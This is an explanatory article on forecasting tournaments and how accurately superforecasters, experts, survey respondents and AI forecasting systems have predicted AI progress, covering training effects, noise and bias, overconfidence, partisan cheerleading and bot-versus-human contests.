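In the first year, the project assigned 1,593 people to different kinds of training and ways of working. Some got 45 minutes of probability training, which taught them to look for similar past cases, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Others learned to imagine alternative futures, and the rest had no training. Some worked alone, some worked alone but could see the distribution of the crowd's forecasts, and some discussed the questions online in teams of up to 25. The second-year experiment had 943 people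 and kept the treatments that worked best.

The table gives average Brier scores from the second year, on questions that stayed open for at least a month. The project added the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so these scores run from 0 to 2 instead of the 0 to 1 used so far. Someone who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.50.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
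| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Among people working alone, training improved scores by 0.02 to 0.04. Teamwork improved untrained people's scores by 0.07 to 0.10. The smallest differences in the table mean little, since trained teams did slightly worse than untrained ones in the first week. Over whole questions, though, both training and teamwork clearly helped in both years. Few people dropped out, so the benefits can't come from weak forecasters leaving the treated groups.

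The passage of time improved accuracy more than either treatment did. The scores of untrained people working alone improved by 0.20 between the first week and the last, as news came in and the outcomes became clearer. Forecasts of AI timelines look years ahead, so the first-week column is the closest comparison. In that week, the same people scored only slightly better than a constant forecast of 50% would on yes-or-no questions. Some of the questions had more than two possible answers, so this comparison slightly understates how well they did.

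It's less clear why the treatments worked. Teams may have helped because members shared news articles and explained their reasoning, because the project taught them to criticise each other constructively, or because they wanted to avoid looking foolish. Training may have helped partly by making people take the task more seriously, since the untrained group did nothing in its place. Comparing the two kinds of training gives a rough check on this. Mellers and colleagues found that probability training worked somewhat better than training in imagining alternative futures. But the two worked about equally well among people who worked alone and answered more than 30 questions, so the content of the training may not matter much.

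The project repeated the training experiment until 2015. Trained people working alone beat untrained ones by 10%, 12%, 6% and 7% in successive years. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) summarises the effect as roughly 8% to 10% a year. The yearly figures leave out anyone who answered 30 questions or fewer. In the first year, trained people tended to answer fewer questions than untrained ones, so those who passed this threshold may have been slightly keener than their untrained counterparts. That could inflate the effect a little, but it's unlikely to explain a benefit in all four years.

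In the tournament's last year, trained forecasters marked which of their lessons they had used in explaining each forecast. Forecasts that used comparison classes, or sets of similar past cases, were more accurate than others. For example, to predict whether a president will lose office within six months, a forecaster can count how often presidents in similar trouble have done so. The lessons in political science made no detectable difference. Forecasters chose which lessons to use, though, and questions with an obvious comparison class may just have been easier. It's also hard to say what the comparison class for AGI would be.

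#### Overconfidence

Moore and colleagues analysed nearly 500,000 forecasts made by 2,860 people over three years. They measured overconfidence as the average probability forecasters gave to the outcomes they thought most likely, minus the proportion of those outcomes that occurred.

| Group | Average confidence | Favourite came true | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
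| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

An hour of training roughly halved overconfidence among people working alone, and the benefit lasted the whole forecasting year. Teams picked the right outcome more often. They also seemed less overconfident, but that reduction wasn't statistically significant.

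Extreme forecasts were less reliable than the averages suggest. When people said they were 100% sure, they were right 84% of the time, compared with 90% when they said they were 95% sure. Mellers and colleagues found that certainty was least justified in the first fifth of the time a question was open, when forecasts of 100% came true only about 70% of the time. People who are sure about a distant AI milestone might do even worse, but these questions were open for about four months on average, so they can't show what happens over decades.

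### People who were already good

The largest gap in the Brier score table is between superforecasters and everyone else, but it is the weakest evidence that tournaments improve people's forecasting. After the first year, the project put its 60 top performers, about the best 2%, in five elite teams. In the middle weeks of second-year questions, these teams scored 0.19, compared with 0.28 for ordinary trained teams.

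This shows that forecasting accuracy isn't all luck. If it were, the 60 would have been average in the second year. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (2015) reports that superforecasters kept their lead two years in a row. Atanasov and colleagues measured this persistence by randomly splitting the questions that 515 people had answered into two halves, and found a correlation of 0.75 between people's scores on each half. Someone who scores two standard deviations better than average on one half should therefore score about one and a half better on the other, since part of the original lead was luck.

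By the same reasoning, the superforecasters should have lost some of their lead in the second year. They didn't, so something probably helped them. Working in elite teams may have contributed, and so may extra effort. Superforecasters answered many more questions than members of ordinary teams that year, and made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6. The new title may have encouraged them. The project couldn't measure how much the elite teams helped, because it put all of its top performers in them. It would have had to randomly assign some top performers to ordinary teams or to work alone.

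People who only want good forecasts don't need to know why superforecasters are good. Atanasov (2023) argues that choosing skilled people may improve a crowd's accuracy more than choosing a better way to ask questions or combine answers. But organisers may need to repeat the selection for each subject. In the Good Judgment Project, people who scored well on tests of fluid intelligence, such as completing patterns, tended to forecast well. But *Predicting progress*, which followed 520 people through a three-year tournament on global trends such as armed conflict and carbon dioxide levels, found that fluid intelligence was of limited help in explaining who was accurate.

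### Noise, bias and averaging

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) examines what improves when the project's treatments work. It distinguishes bias, which pushes forecasts in a consistent direction, from noise, which is variation in forecasts unrelated to the outcome. It illustrates this with forecasts of whether a fair coin will land heads twice in a row, which has a 25% chance. The last column gives the expected Brier score on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

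| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only that the coin is fair | always 25% | 0.188 |
| Has seen the first toss | 0% or 50% | 0.125 |
| Has seen an unrelated toss and thinks it was the first | 0% or 50% | 0.250 |
| Thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time | always 36% | 0.200 |

The two people who say 0% or 50% give equally varied forecasts. For the person who saw the first toss, this variation follows the outcome, so it is information. For the person who saw the unrelated toss it is pure noise, and they would do better to ignore what they saw and always say 25%. In general, if $X$ is the forecast and $Y$ the outcome, the variation in forecasts divides into

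$$\operatorname{Var}(X)=\underbrace{\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y)}_{\text{information}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(X)-\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y)}_{\text{noise}}.$$

In the coin example, both people's forecasts have a variance of 0.0625. The covariance is also 0.0625 for the person who saw the first toss, so that person's forecasts contain no noise. The covariance is zero for the other person.

Satopää and colleagues' full model applies this idea to hidden quantities instead of probabilities. In the model, an event happens if the sum of all the relevant signals is above zero, and each forecaster sees a partial and distorted version of that sum. The model estimates how much of each treatment's benefit came from changes in bias, information and noise. The effect of changing one depends on the levels of the other two, so the researchers calculated the contributions for all six orders in which the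 three could be changed and averaged them. The table shows the results for forecasts made 30 days before a question closed, as percentages of the comparison group's Brier score.

| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, people working alone | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Training, teams | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Teamwork, untrained people | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
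| Teamwork, trained people | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Superforecasters against trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

Noise reduction was the largest part of every improvement. It accounted for nearly 90% of the benefit of training people who worked alone, but only about half of the superforecasters' advantage over other trained teams. The training result is surprising because the project had designed the training to correct biases.

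The surprise comes partly from how the model defines noise and bias. Random errors make forecasts too extreme on average, so the model treats overconfidence as noise. If a lesson persuades people to say 85% instead of 95%, measured noise will fall even if they are no more consistent than before. The reduction in noise may therefore be partly the same effect as the reduction in overconfidence that Moore and colleagues found. "Bias" covers only a general tendency to expect too much or too little change from the status quo. Most groups in the project expected too much, since change happened on only about one question in five.

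This is discouraging for AI timelines, because the public and the experts both expected too little progress on mathematics and programming benchmarks. Under the model, underestimates like these would count as bias, and training hardly reduced bias.

Averaging has the same limitation, because it doesn't remove errors that everyone shares. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues) found that simple averaging of forecasts from geopolitical tournaments works almost entirely by reducing noise. More complex methods, including prediction markets, also reduced bias and extracted more information. None of these methods changes what the forecasters believe.

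### Small, frequent revisions

The most accurate forecasters revise often and by small amounts. In Atanasov and colleagues' sample, people made an average of two forecasts per question and moved by 20 percentage points when they revised. Superforecasters made about five and moved by 11 points. The researchers measured people's revision habits on half of the questions and used them to predict accuracy on the other half, so that the two measures came from different forecasts.

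On the project's 0-to-2 scale, where lower scores are better, a typical untrained forecaster who made 20-point revisions would score 0.36. The predicted score was 0.33 for forecasters who made 10-point revisions and 0.39 for those who made 31-point revisions. It was also 0.33 for those who revised more often than average. People who often re-entered the same forecast did slightly worse than those who seldom did.

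Forecasters who make smaller revisions can score better simply because their first forecasts were better, so their accuracy doesn't show that people should revise by less. Suppose two people forecast an event that later happens. Ines forecasts 80%, then 85%, then 90%, while Karl forecasts 30%, then 60%, then 90%. Ines has smaller revisions and a better average score, but only because her first forecast was better. If Karl had copied her five-point steps, he would have ended at 40% and scored far worse.

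Atanasov and colleagues' results fit this explanation. People who made small revisions had a large advantage on their first forecasts and a much smaller one on their last. When the researchers recalculated everyone's forecasts with larger or smaller revisions, they found that making revisions 20% to 30% larger would have improved accuracy, but only by about 0.3%. The average forecaster's revisions were therefore, if anything, slightly too small, even though the best forecasters made smaller revisions than others.

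Frequent revision is a more plausible cause of accuracy. People who revised their forecasts often were no more accurate than others at the start but considerably more accurate by the end, as one would expect if they were using new information. But they may also have read the most about each question, and changing a forecast every week without reading anything would not make it more accurate.

Members of the project write in Scientific American that trained people revised their forecasts more often and by smaller amounts, and were also more accurate. Because the project assigned training at random, we can conclude that training caused both differences. But the experiment doesn't show that the revisions improved accuracy, because training may have improved people's first forecasts and left them with less to correct.

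### Whether forecasting moderates political views

Supporters of tournaments hope that they will calm political arguments as well as improve forecasts. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) presents them as a way to improve the quality of debate. The reasoning is that a person who says a president will "either trigger a ruinous trade war or save U.S. factory workers" must, in a tournament, give each outcome a probability and then see what happens. Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Hal Arkes make this argument in an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018), and they went on to test it.

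One study used a two-year tournament on events in US domestic politics. According to Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, people who actively took part had less polarised policy preferences than people who didn't forecast. They also described their own politics as more moderate and thought the other side was more moderate too. Harford (2018), in *Why good forecasters become better people*, takes the study to suggest that making forecasts improves people's character.

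Comparing active forecasters with everyone else is not enough to show that forecasting makes people more moderate. Even if researchers choose at random whom to invite, people decide how actively to take part. Someone who already sees merit in both sides may find it easier to spend two years putting probabilities on political events, while a committed partisan may get bored or annoyed and stop. The active forecasters would then be more moderate at the end even if their views hadn't changed. The most convincing evidence would come from comparing everyone invited to forecast, including those who gave up, with everyone in a randomly chosen control group.

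If forecasting moderates people's beliefs, it may do so by teaching them how often their confident expectations fail, as Mellers, Tetlock and Arkes suggest. But moderate beliefs aren't always more accurate. Suppose one person was certain in 2025 that AI would prove a famous conjecture within two years, and another thought it never would. If a tournament moved both to 50% and AI then proved the conjecture in that time, the tournament would have made the first person's forecast less accurate.

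### Belief and cheering

People may also moderate what they say without changing what they believe. Some survey respondents give the answer that makes their party look good even though they suspect it's wrong. Political scientists call this partisan cheerleading, and they test for it by paying people for correct answers.

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, asked Americans factual questions that Democrats and Republicans tend to answer differently. Offering some respondents, chosen at random, a small payment for each correct answer reduced the gap between the parties by more than half. When the researchers also offered a smaller payment for answering "don't know", the gap fell by about 80%.

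Paying for "don't know" matters because many people have no real belief to report. If a survey pays $1 for a correct answer and 60 cents for "don't know", someone who is 90% sure expects to earn 90 cents by answering, while someone torn equally between two answers expects only 50 cents from a guess and does better to say "don't know". If the survey pays only for correct answers, the undecided person loses nothing by choosing the answer that suits their party, and the researchers will count that guess as a belief.

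In *You Cannot Be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) found that payment also reduced partisan differences in what people said about the economy. Participants in these experiments received no new facts with the offer of money, so the payments must have made them answer more sincerely or think harder about what they already knew.

Paid answers aren't a perfect measure of belief either. A person who thinks the government fakes its unemployment figures can still give the official number to earn a dollar. Payment would then hide a sincere disagreement, so the true gap in beliefs may be larger than the gap in paid answers.

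In a tournament, then, partisans might give more moderate forecasts from the first day only because cheering would lower their scores. Their forecasts would better reflect their beliefs, but the beliefs would not have changed. Cheering can't so easily explain the results of Mellers, Tetlock and Arkes, because they asked about policy preferences, which have no correct answer to reward. Cheering probably has little effect on the public's AI timelines, since there is little sign so far that people use timelines to show party loyalty.

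### Whether scoring itself corrects beliefs

The strongest claim for tournaments is that keeping score is enough to make people's beliefs more accurate. The Good Judgment Project can't confirm this, because it scored everyone and showed everyone their scores. LEAP can't either, because it offers accuracy prizes to all its panellists. In a proper test, a random half of the participants would make the same forecasts without being scored. Some of the scored half would see their scores throughout, and the rest only at the end. Comparing the groups would separate the effect of wanting a good score from the effect of learning from earlier scores.

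Without such a test, researchers have compared the project's volunteers with people in other studies. Even volunteers who worked alone without training were only 4 points overconfident. Moore and colleagues compared this with an average of 9 points in a review of earlier research, and 12 points among the political experts Tetlock studied for his 2005 book. Those experts had no incentive to be accurate and got no prompt feedback. Moore and colleagues think scoring and feedback were probably crucial to the volunteers' good calibration.

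Tetlock's results on short-term questions weaken this argument. His experts were more than 20 points overconfident about long-term outcomes in their own fields, but only about 3 points overconfident about short-term outcomes in other fields. The second figure is the fairer comparison, because the project's volunteers weren't specialists and most of their questions closed within months. On similar questions, experts without the tournament's incentives or feedback were about as well calibrated as untrained volunteers who had both. This suggests that the short deadlines explain much of the difference. It doesn't prove that scoring had no effect, because the two studies measured different people on different questions.

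Moore and colleagues found that people who had taken part for three years were no better calibrated than those who had taken part for one, which suggests that feedback did not teach them to be well calibrated. Volunteers were well calibrated from the outset. Knowing about the scores may have made them careful immediately, or the project may have attracted careful people. The comparison between newcomers and veterans is also limited because people chose whether to stay.

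Ranking forecasters by score can make their forecasts worse. Satopää and colleagues noticed that superforecasters were less biased than ordinary trained teams for most of a question's life, but became more biased in roughly the last ten days, when they gave change too low a probability. The researchers suspect that some were rounding small probabilities down to zero in the hope of coming first, even though a surprise was still possible.

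Gains in accuracy on scored questions may also fail to carry over to other beliefs. In a 1980 experiment that Moore and colleagues describe, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff gave people 45 minutes of instruction on calibration, followed by 22 one-hour test sessions. This experiment and a later one with six two-hour sessions produced some improvement, but it faded with time and was of limited use on other kinds of task.

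Whether people apply lessons from short-term questions to long-term ones matters a great deal for AI timelines, because few forecasts about them will resolve soon. Suppose a volunteer learns after a year of short-term questions that only 80% of the forecasts she made with 90% confidence came true. She then has good reason to widen her range for the arrival of AGI too. None of these experiments tested whether people in her position do so.

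## How tournament forecasters have done on AI

Superforecasters earned that title mostly on geopolitical questions that closed within months. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 of them and 80 experts about AI and other threats to humanity. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more than the experts.

### What the XPT's participants expected

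The tournament ran from June to October 2022, so the last forecasts came about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, says participants first forecast alone and then joined teams. Each team wrote a document giving the best argument for its median forecast, the case for higher and lower forecasts, and the team's main disagreements. The organisers rewarded participants for accuracy and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

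By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute reports how much probability each group had given to four of AI's achievements:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
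| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster would give an average probability of 50%, not 100%, to AI doing at least as well as it did, because results land above such a forecaster's median half the time. If these percentages measure that probability and the four questions were unrelated, a calibrated forecaster would average 9.7% or less, as the superforecasters did, about one time in 1,000, and 24.6% or less, as the experts did, about one time in 25. If all four questions depended on a single breakthrough, the chances would be about one in ten and one in four. AI results are related, though not that closely, so the superforecasters were probably biased and the experts may just have been unlucky.

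Both groups expected too much of green technology, so general caution about technology can't explain their error on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

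The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did on both AI and climate, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate. To choose the more accurate group on either subject in 2022, someone would have needed to know whether the technology was about to speed up. When experts forecast in their own fields, their overall accuracy was nearly identical to the superforecasters'.

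### The public and two simple rules

Both groups did far better than a separate public sample of college graduates, largely from Britain and the United States. The graduates scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile of participants. But they had only answered a survey, while the participants had spent months reading, arguing and revising. The gap therefore reflects effort as well as skill, and it doesn't show that taking part made anyone more accurate.

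Some of the graduates' answers are also hard to reconcile. Their median date for human extinction was 2500, and their median for the number of people born from 2023 onwards was 9 billion. At the present rate of about 130 million births a year, the total would reach 9 billion by about 2092. The two medians may come from different people, but Williams also considers the number of births too low for an extinction date of 2500. The question's format mattered even more. When the organisers asked the public about extinction in odds instead of percentages, the estimates were about a million times lower. People whose answers change that much probably don't have a settled belief that a better forecast could correct.

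Individual participants were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts and probably beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

Both rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would have been useless for predicting an AI's first gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, since it gives that event no chance until it has happened. The rule would have done much worse in a tournament with more questions about AI.

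### Why the two sides didn't persuade each other

The XPT's AI experts gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

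This is puzzling because a competent person's forecast is evidence. If the two sides had trusted each other's judgement as much as their own, they should have met somewhere around 1%. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely on distant questions, where they didn't risk being embarrassed by a bad score any time soon. The researchers point out that people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run. These people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

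The first observation is weak evidence of bias, because someone who believes that only much more capable AI will be dangerous should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The second is stronger evidence, because the worried participants were wrong about what other participants had forecast, which is a matter of fact.

Each side could also reasonably discount the other's view. A superforecaster might suspect that people take up AI safety because they are already worried, so an expert's alarm would be nearly as likely if the danger were small. An expert might object that superforecasters had proved themselves on questions that resolve within months, not decades. Anyone who accepts one of these arguments and applies Bayes' theorem correctly will barely revise their view after hearing the other side's forecast.

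Participants later gave more mundane explanations. Some said that people had been forecasting for months by the time superforecasters and experts met, and that not everyone was still interested. Others thought written comment threads were a poor way to argue about something so complicated.

More discussion probably wouldn't have helped much. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to find questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds. The concerned group, all experts, gave a 20% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Learning the answer to even the best question they found would, on average, close the gap by only about one percentage point.

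Yet the two groups nearly agreed about timelines. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause a disaster, such as the death of half the population, within the next 1,000 years, and the sceptics gave 30%. They disagreed mostly about how soon powerful AI would become dangerous. A low estimate of risk this century is therefore weak evidence of when someone expects powerful AI.

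#### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between XPT participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the risks by 2100. The short-run scores therefore didn't show whose long-run forecasts to trust, which the organisers had hoped they would.

This doesn't show that skill at short-run forecasting is irrelevant to long-run forecasting. With only 38 questions, luck accounts for much of the difference in people's scores, which obscures any real relationship. If skill accounted for a quarter of the variation in scores and had a true correlation of 0.2 with views on AI risk, the observed correlation would be about 0.1, too small to distinguish reliably from zero with 169 people. Even a strong correlation would only show what the accurate forecasters believed about 2100, and those beliefs could still be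 wrong.

### A survey of people who follow AI

Another set of forecasters did much better on benchmarks. The website AI Digest asked visitors around the start of 2025 to forecast AI's progress that year, and 421 people responded, mostly after seeing the survey on X or in the site's newsletter. They were enthusiasts and worriers, often both. Three quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

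| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's standard) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
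| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because more than half of the year's rise was already public when most respondents made their forecasts. OpenAI announced while the survey was open that its o3 model had scored 24%, and according to the AI Futures Project, 275 of the 413 respondents answered after that. On Cybench, by contrast, respondents predicted less than 60% of the rise. Some thought companies would avoid publishing high scores in case these made their models look dangerous.

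The revenue forecast was too low partly because its starting figure, $4.7 billion, was old. That figure relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, and the correct total for the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, more than a third below the result.

Respondents also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from its models in cybersecurity, a 65% chance for autonomy and a 30% chance for biological or similar weapons. All three ratings went up. The forecasts' average Brier score is 0.26, about what someone would get by saying 50% every time.

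Half the respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The respondents' benchmark forecasts were good, and the AI Futures Project says the results would "naively" put the world on track for 2030. The qualification matters because people can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about what those scores mean. Respondents who expected this milestone after 2030 forecast the year's events just as well as those who expected it sooner, so the results give no reason to prefer either group's timeline.

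It's also hard to say why this survey's benchmark forecasts were better than the XPT's. The respondents followed AI closely, but they were also forecasting one year ahead instead of nearly three, and they had already seen two years of rapid progress since ChatGPT.

### Why skill at geopolitics carried over so poorly

Forecasting contests about AI began before the XPT. In 2019, Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The questions covered events from six months to more than six years ahead. By June 2023, 69 had resolved unambiguously, so more than a third were still unscored after about four years. In a 2022 contest on a similar site, Hypermind, forecasters underestimated progress on most AI benchmarks but overestimated it on one that tested how robust models were.

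The habits that win geopolitical tournaments may contribute to forecasters' errors on AI. In the Good Judgment Project's tournament, the status quo changed on only about one question in five, so forecasters were right to expect little change. Suppose someone learns to give every proposed change a 20% chance. If 20% of the changes happen, their Brier score is 0.16. If they use the same rule on AI milestones, and AI reaches 70% of them, their score is 0.46, much worse than the 0.25 they would get by saying 50% every time.

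Forecasters may also have had too little time to learn from their mistakes. Someone who misjudges an election finds out on election night and can do better at the next one, but the XPT's participants waited until 2025 to learn that they had been too pessimistic about the Olympiad. Knowing more about AI seems to have helped the experts, but not enough to make their forecasts good.

None of this explains why superforecasters were too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture. A habit of expecting little change should have made them less optimistic. Perhaps they had no good way to tell which technologies would advance quickly, in which case it was partly luck whether each forecast was too high or too low.

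Between 2025 and 2026, superforecasters in LEAP raised their estimates of AI's impact more than the experts or the public did, and they now give the earliest date of the three groups for AI completing a day's work on software. It's too early to say whether their beliefs have become more accurate.

A more recent miss suggests that forecasters still underestimate AI. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters, both human and AI, gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. In November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge had found with Claude. Alexander, who writes about forecasting and had spoken to researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, says that top forecasters have underestimated AI every year, though some experts doubt that there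 is any special problem to explain.

Bias is now a better explanation than bad luck for the forecasters' misses, even allowing for how closely AI results are related. The doubters are right that any single miss could be bad luck, but this one follows four in the XPT and several on LEAP's benchmarks, all in the same direction.

The XPT offers another test in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists. This test is odd because it depends on one person's judgement, but a yes would count much more heavily against the superforecasters than against the experts.

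### Whether published forecasts change the public's beliefs

A published forecast can correct people's timelines only if they see it, understand it and trust it. Few Americans are likely to look for one, since under 1% of them name technology as the country's most important problem. Those who do see one may misunderstand it. Even LEAP's organisers once reported a predicted share of votes as a probability.

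Two findings give reason to doubt that people will trust a forecast either. In Menon and Zhang's experiment, readers responded almost the same way whether experts expected mass automation in 2026, 2030 or 2060. In the XPT, people argued with informed opponents for months and hardly changed their views.

Neither result settles how the public would respond to a tournament's forecasts. Menon and Zhang's readers saw a date and a reference to experts, but no probability or record of past accuracy. The XPT's participants had thought hard about their positions, whereas many members of the public have hardly thought about AI timelines and might be easier to persuade. Battiston and colleagues found that opinions about AI and jobs were easy to shift, though the effect on policy preferences didn't last.

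An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving randomly chosen people the same forecast with different descriptions. Some would read only that experts had made it, while others would also see how often the forecasters had been right before. If the second group's estimates moved further toward the forecast, the difference would be due to the track record. Asking everyone again after a few months would show whether they had changed their minds or just repeated a number they had recently read.

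Moving people towards tournament forecasts wouldn't always make them more accurate. Suppose that in 2022 Hana gave AI a 40% chance of Olympiad gold by mid-2025. She knows that her errors are usually twice as large as the superforecasters', so she gives their 2.3% forecast four times the weight of her own. Her forecast falls to about 10%, and her Brier score worsens from 0.36 to 0.81. Her rule would work well over many unrelated questions, but it fails when the people she defers to share a bias that she lacks.

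Most people may want more than a bare probability. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) argues that decision-makers also need to know why something is likely and what would make it more or less so. Alexander finds that politicians rarely take forecasts seriously, but that people in the rationalist and effective altruism movements, many of whom already work on AI safety, are easy to interest in them. Published forecasts may therefore mostly influence a small group very unlike the public.

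### AI systems that forecast

Until recently, it was hard to get a skilled forecast on a question of one's own choosing. Alexander says a team of superforecasters would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, while prediction markets and Metaculus covered only a small range of popular questions. AI systems can now do much of this work for far less money.

These systems usually combine language models with software that manages their research. Cassi AI's system divides a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards what is irrelevant or out of date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and produces the final probability. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, estimates that an AI can do in half an hour what would take a person a week. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic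 for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for a question about the Pope's travels.

Language models have improved quickly at forecasting. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested models on 464 Metaculus questions. The best appeared to beat the human crowd but were still significantly less accurate than a group of experts. A year later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. If the best of these systems, Cassi's, were exactly as accurate as superforecasters, a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur 41% of the time.

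Metaculus has compared people and AI more directly by having both forecast the same questions at the same time. A team of ten professional forecasters, or "Pros", competes against the ten best bots, and each team's forecast is an average of its members'. The score is based on the logarithms of the probabilities each team gave to the actual outcome. If the Pros gave a 60% chance to something that happened, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 49%.

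| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The Pros' lead over the bots in the last two seasons was not statistically significant. Metaculus reports that in the spring the Pros were ahead on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot that season. In the summer only four did, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

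#### Objections to the comparison

Good Judgment, which has a financial interest in the result because it sells human forecasts, disputes the ForecastBench finding in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. It points out that the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, while AI systems now answer different ones. The benchmark's organisers adjust for question difficulty but acknowledge that the comparison grows less reliable with time. They planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

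The other main objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and the systems can see the market price. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* notes that forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a 0.994 correlation with those prices. *The copier line*, an analysis from August 2026, compared 527 entries with the prices they had seen. It found that 437 were significantly worse than the price, and that the other 90 could plausibly have had no advantage over it.

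That is a serious problem for judging whether the systems can forecast those questions well on their own. It doesn't apply to the Metaculus contest in the same way, because the organisers hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots. It also matters less for questions that no market covers, provided the system does as well without a market price.

For AI timelines, the larger worry is that AI systems may underestimate fast change just as people do. The 5% forecast for a Millennium Prize Problem came from top AI systems as well as top human forecasters. Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters favour the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. Most of the questions behind these results resolved within months, so a system that matches superforecasters on them hasn't shown that it can predict when AGI will arrive.

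### Whether AI help makes ordinary people better forecasters

The simplest way for people to benefit from an AI forecaster is to copy its answers. If someone who usually scores 0.25 adopts the forecasts of a system that scores 0.15, their stated forecasts improve immediately, even if they learn nothing.

An imperfect AI can also help. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* states one such finding in its title, and averaging could explain it. Suppose that events of some kind happen 80% of the time, and a person gives them a 95% chance while an AI gives them 60%. Both are badly calibrated, but their average, 77.5%, is close to the true rate. Averaging won't help much if the person and the AI both expect too little progress, because errors in the same direction don't cancel.

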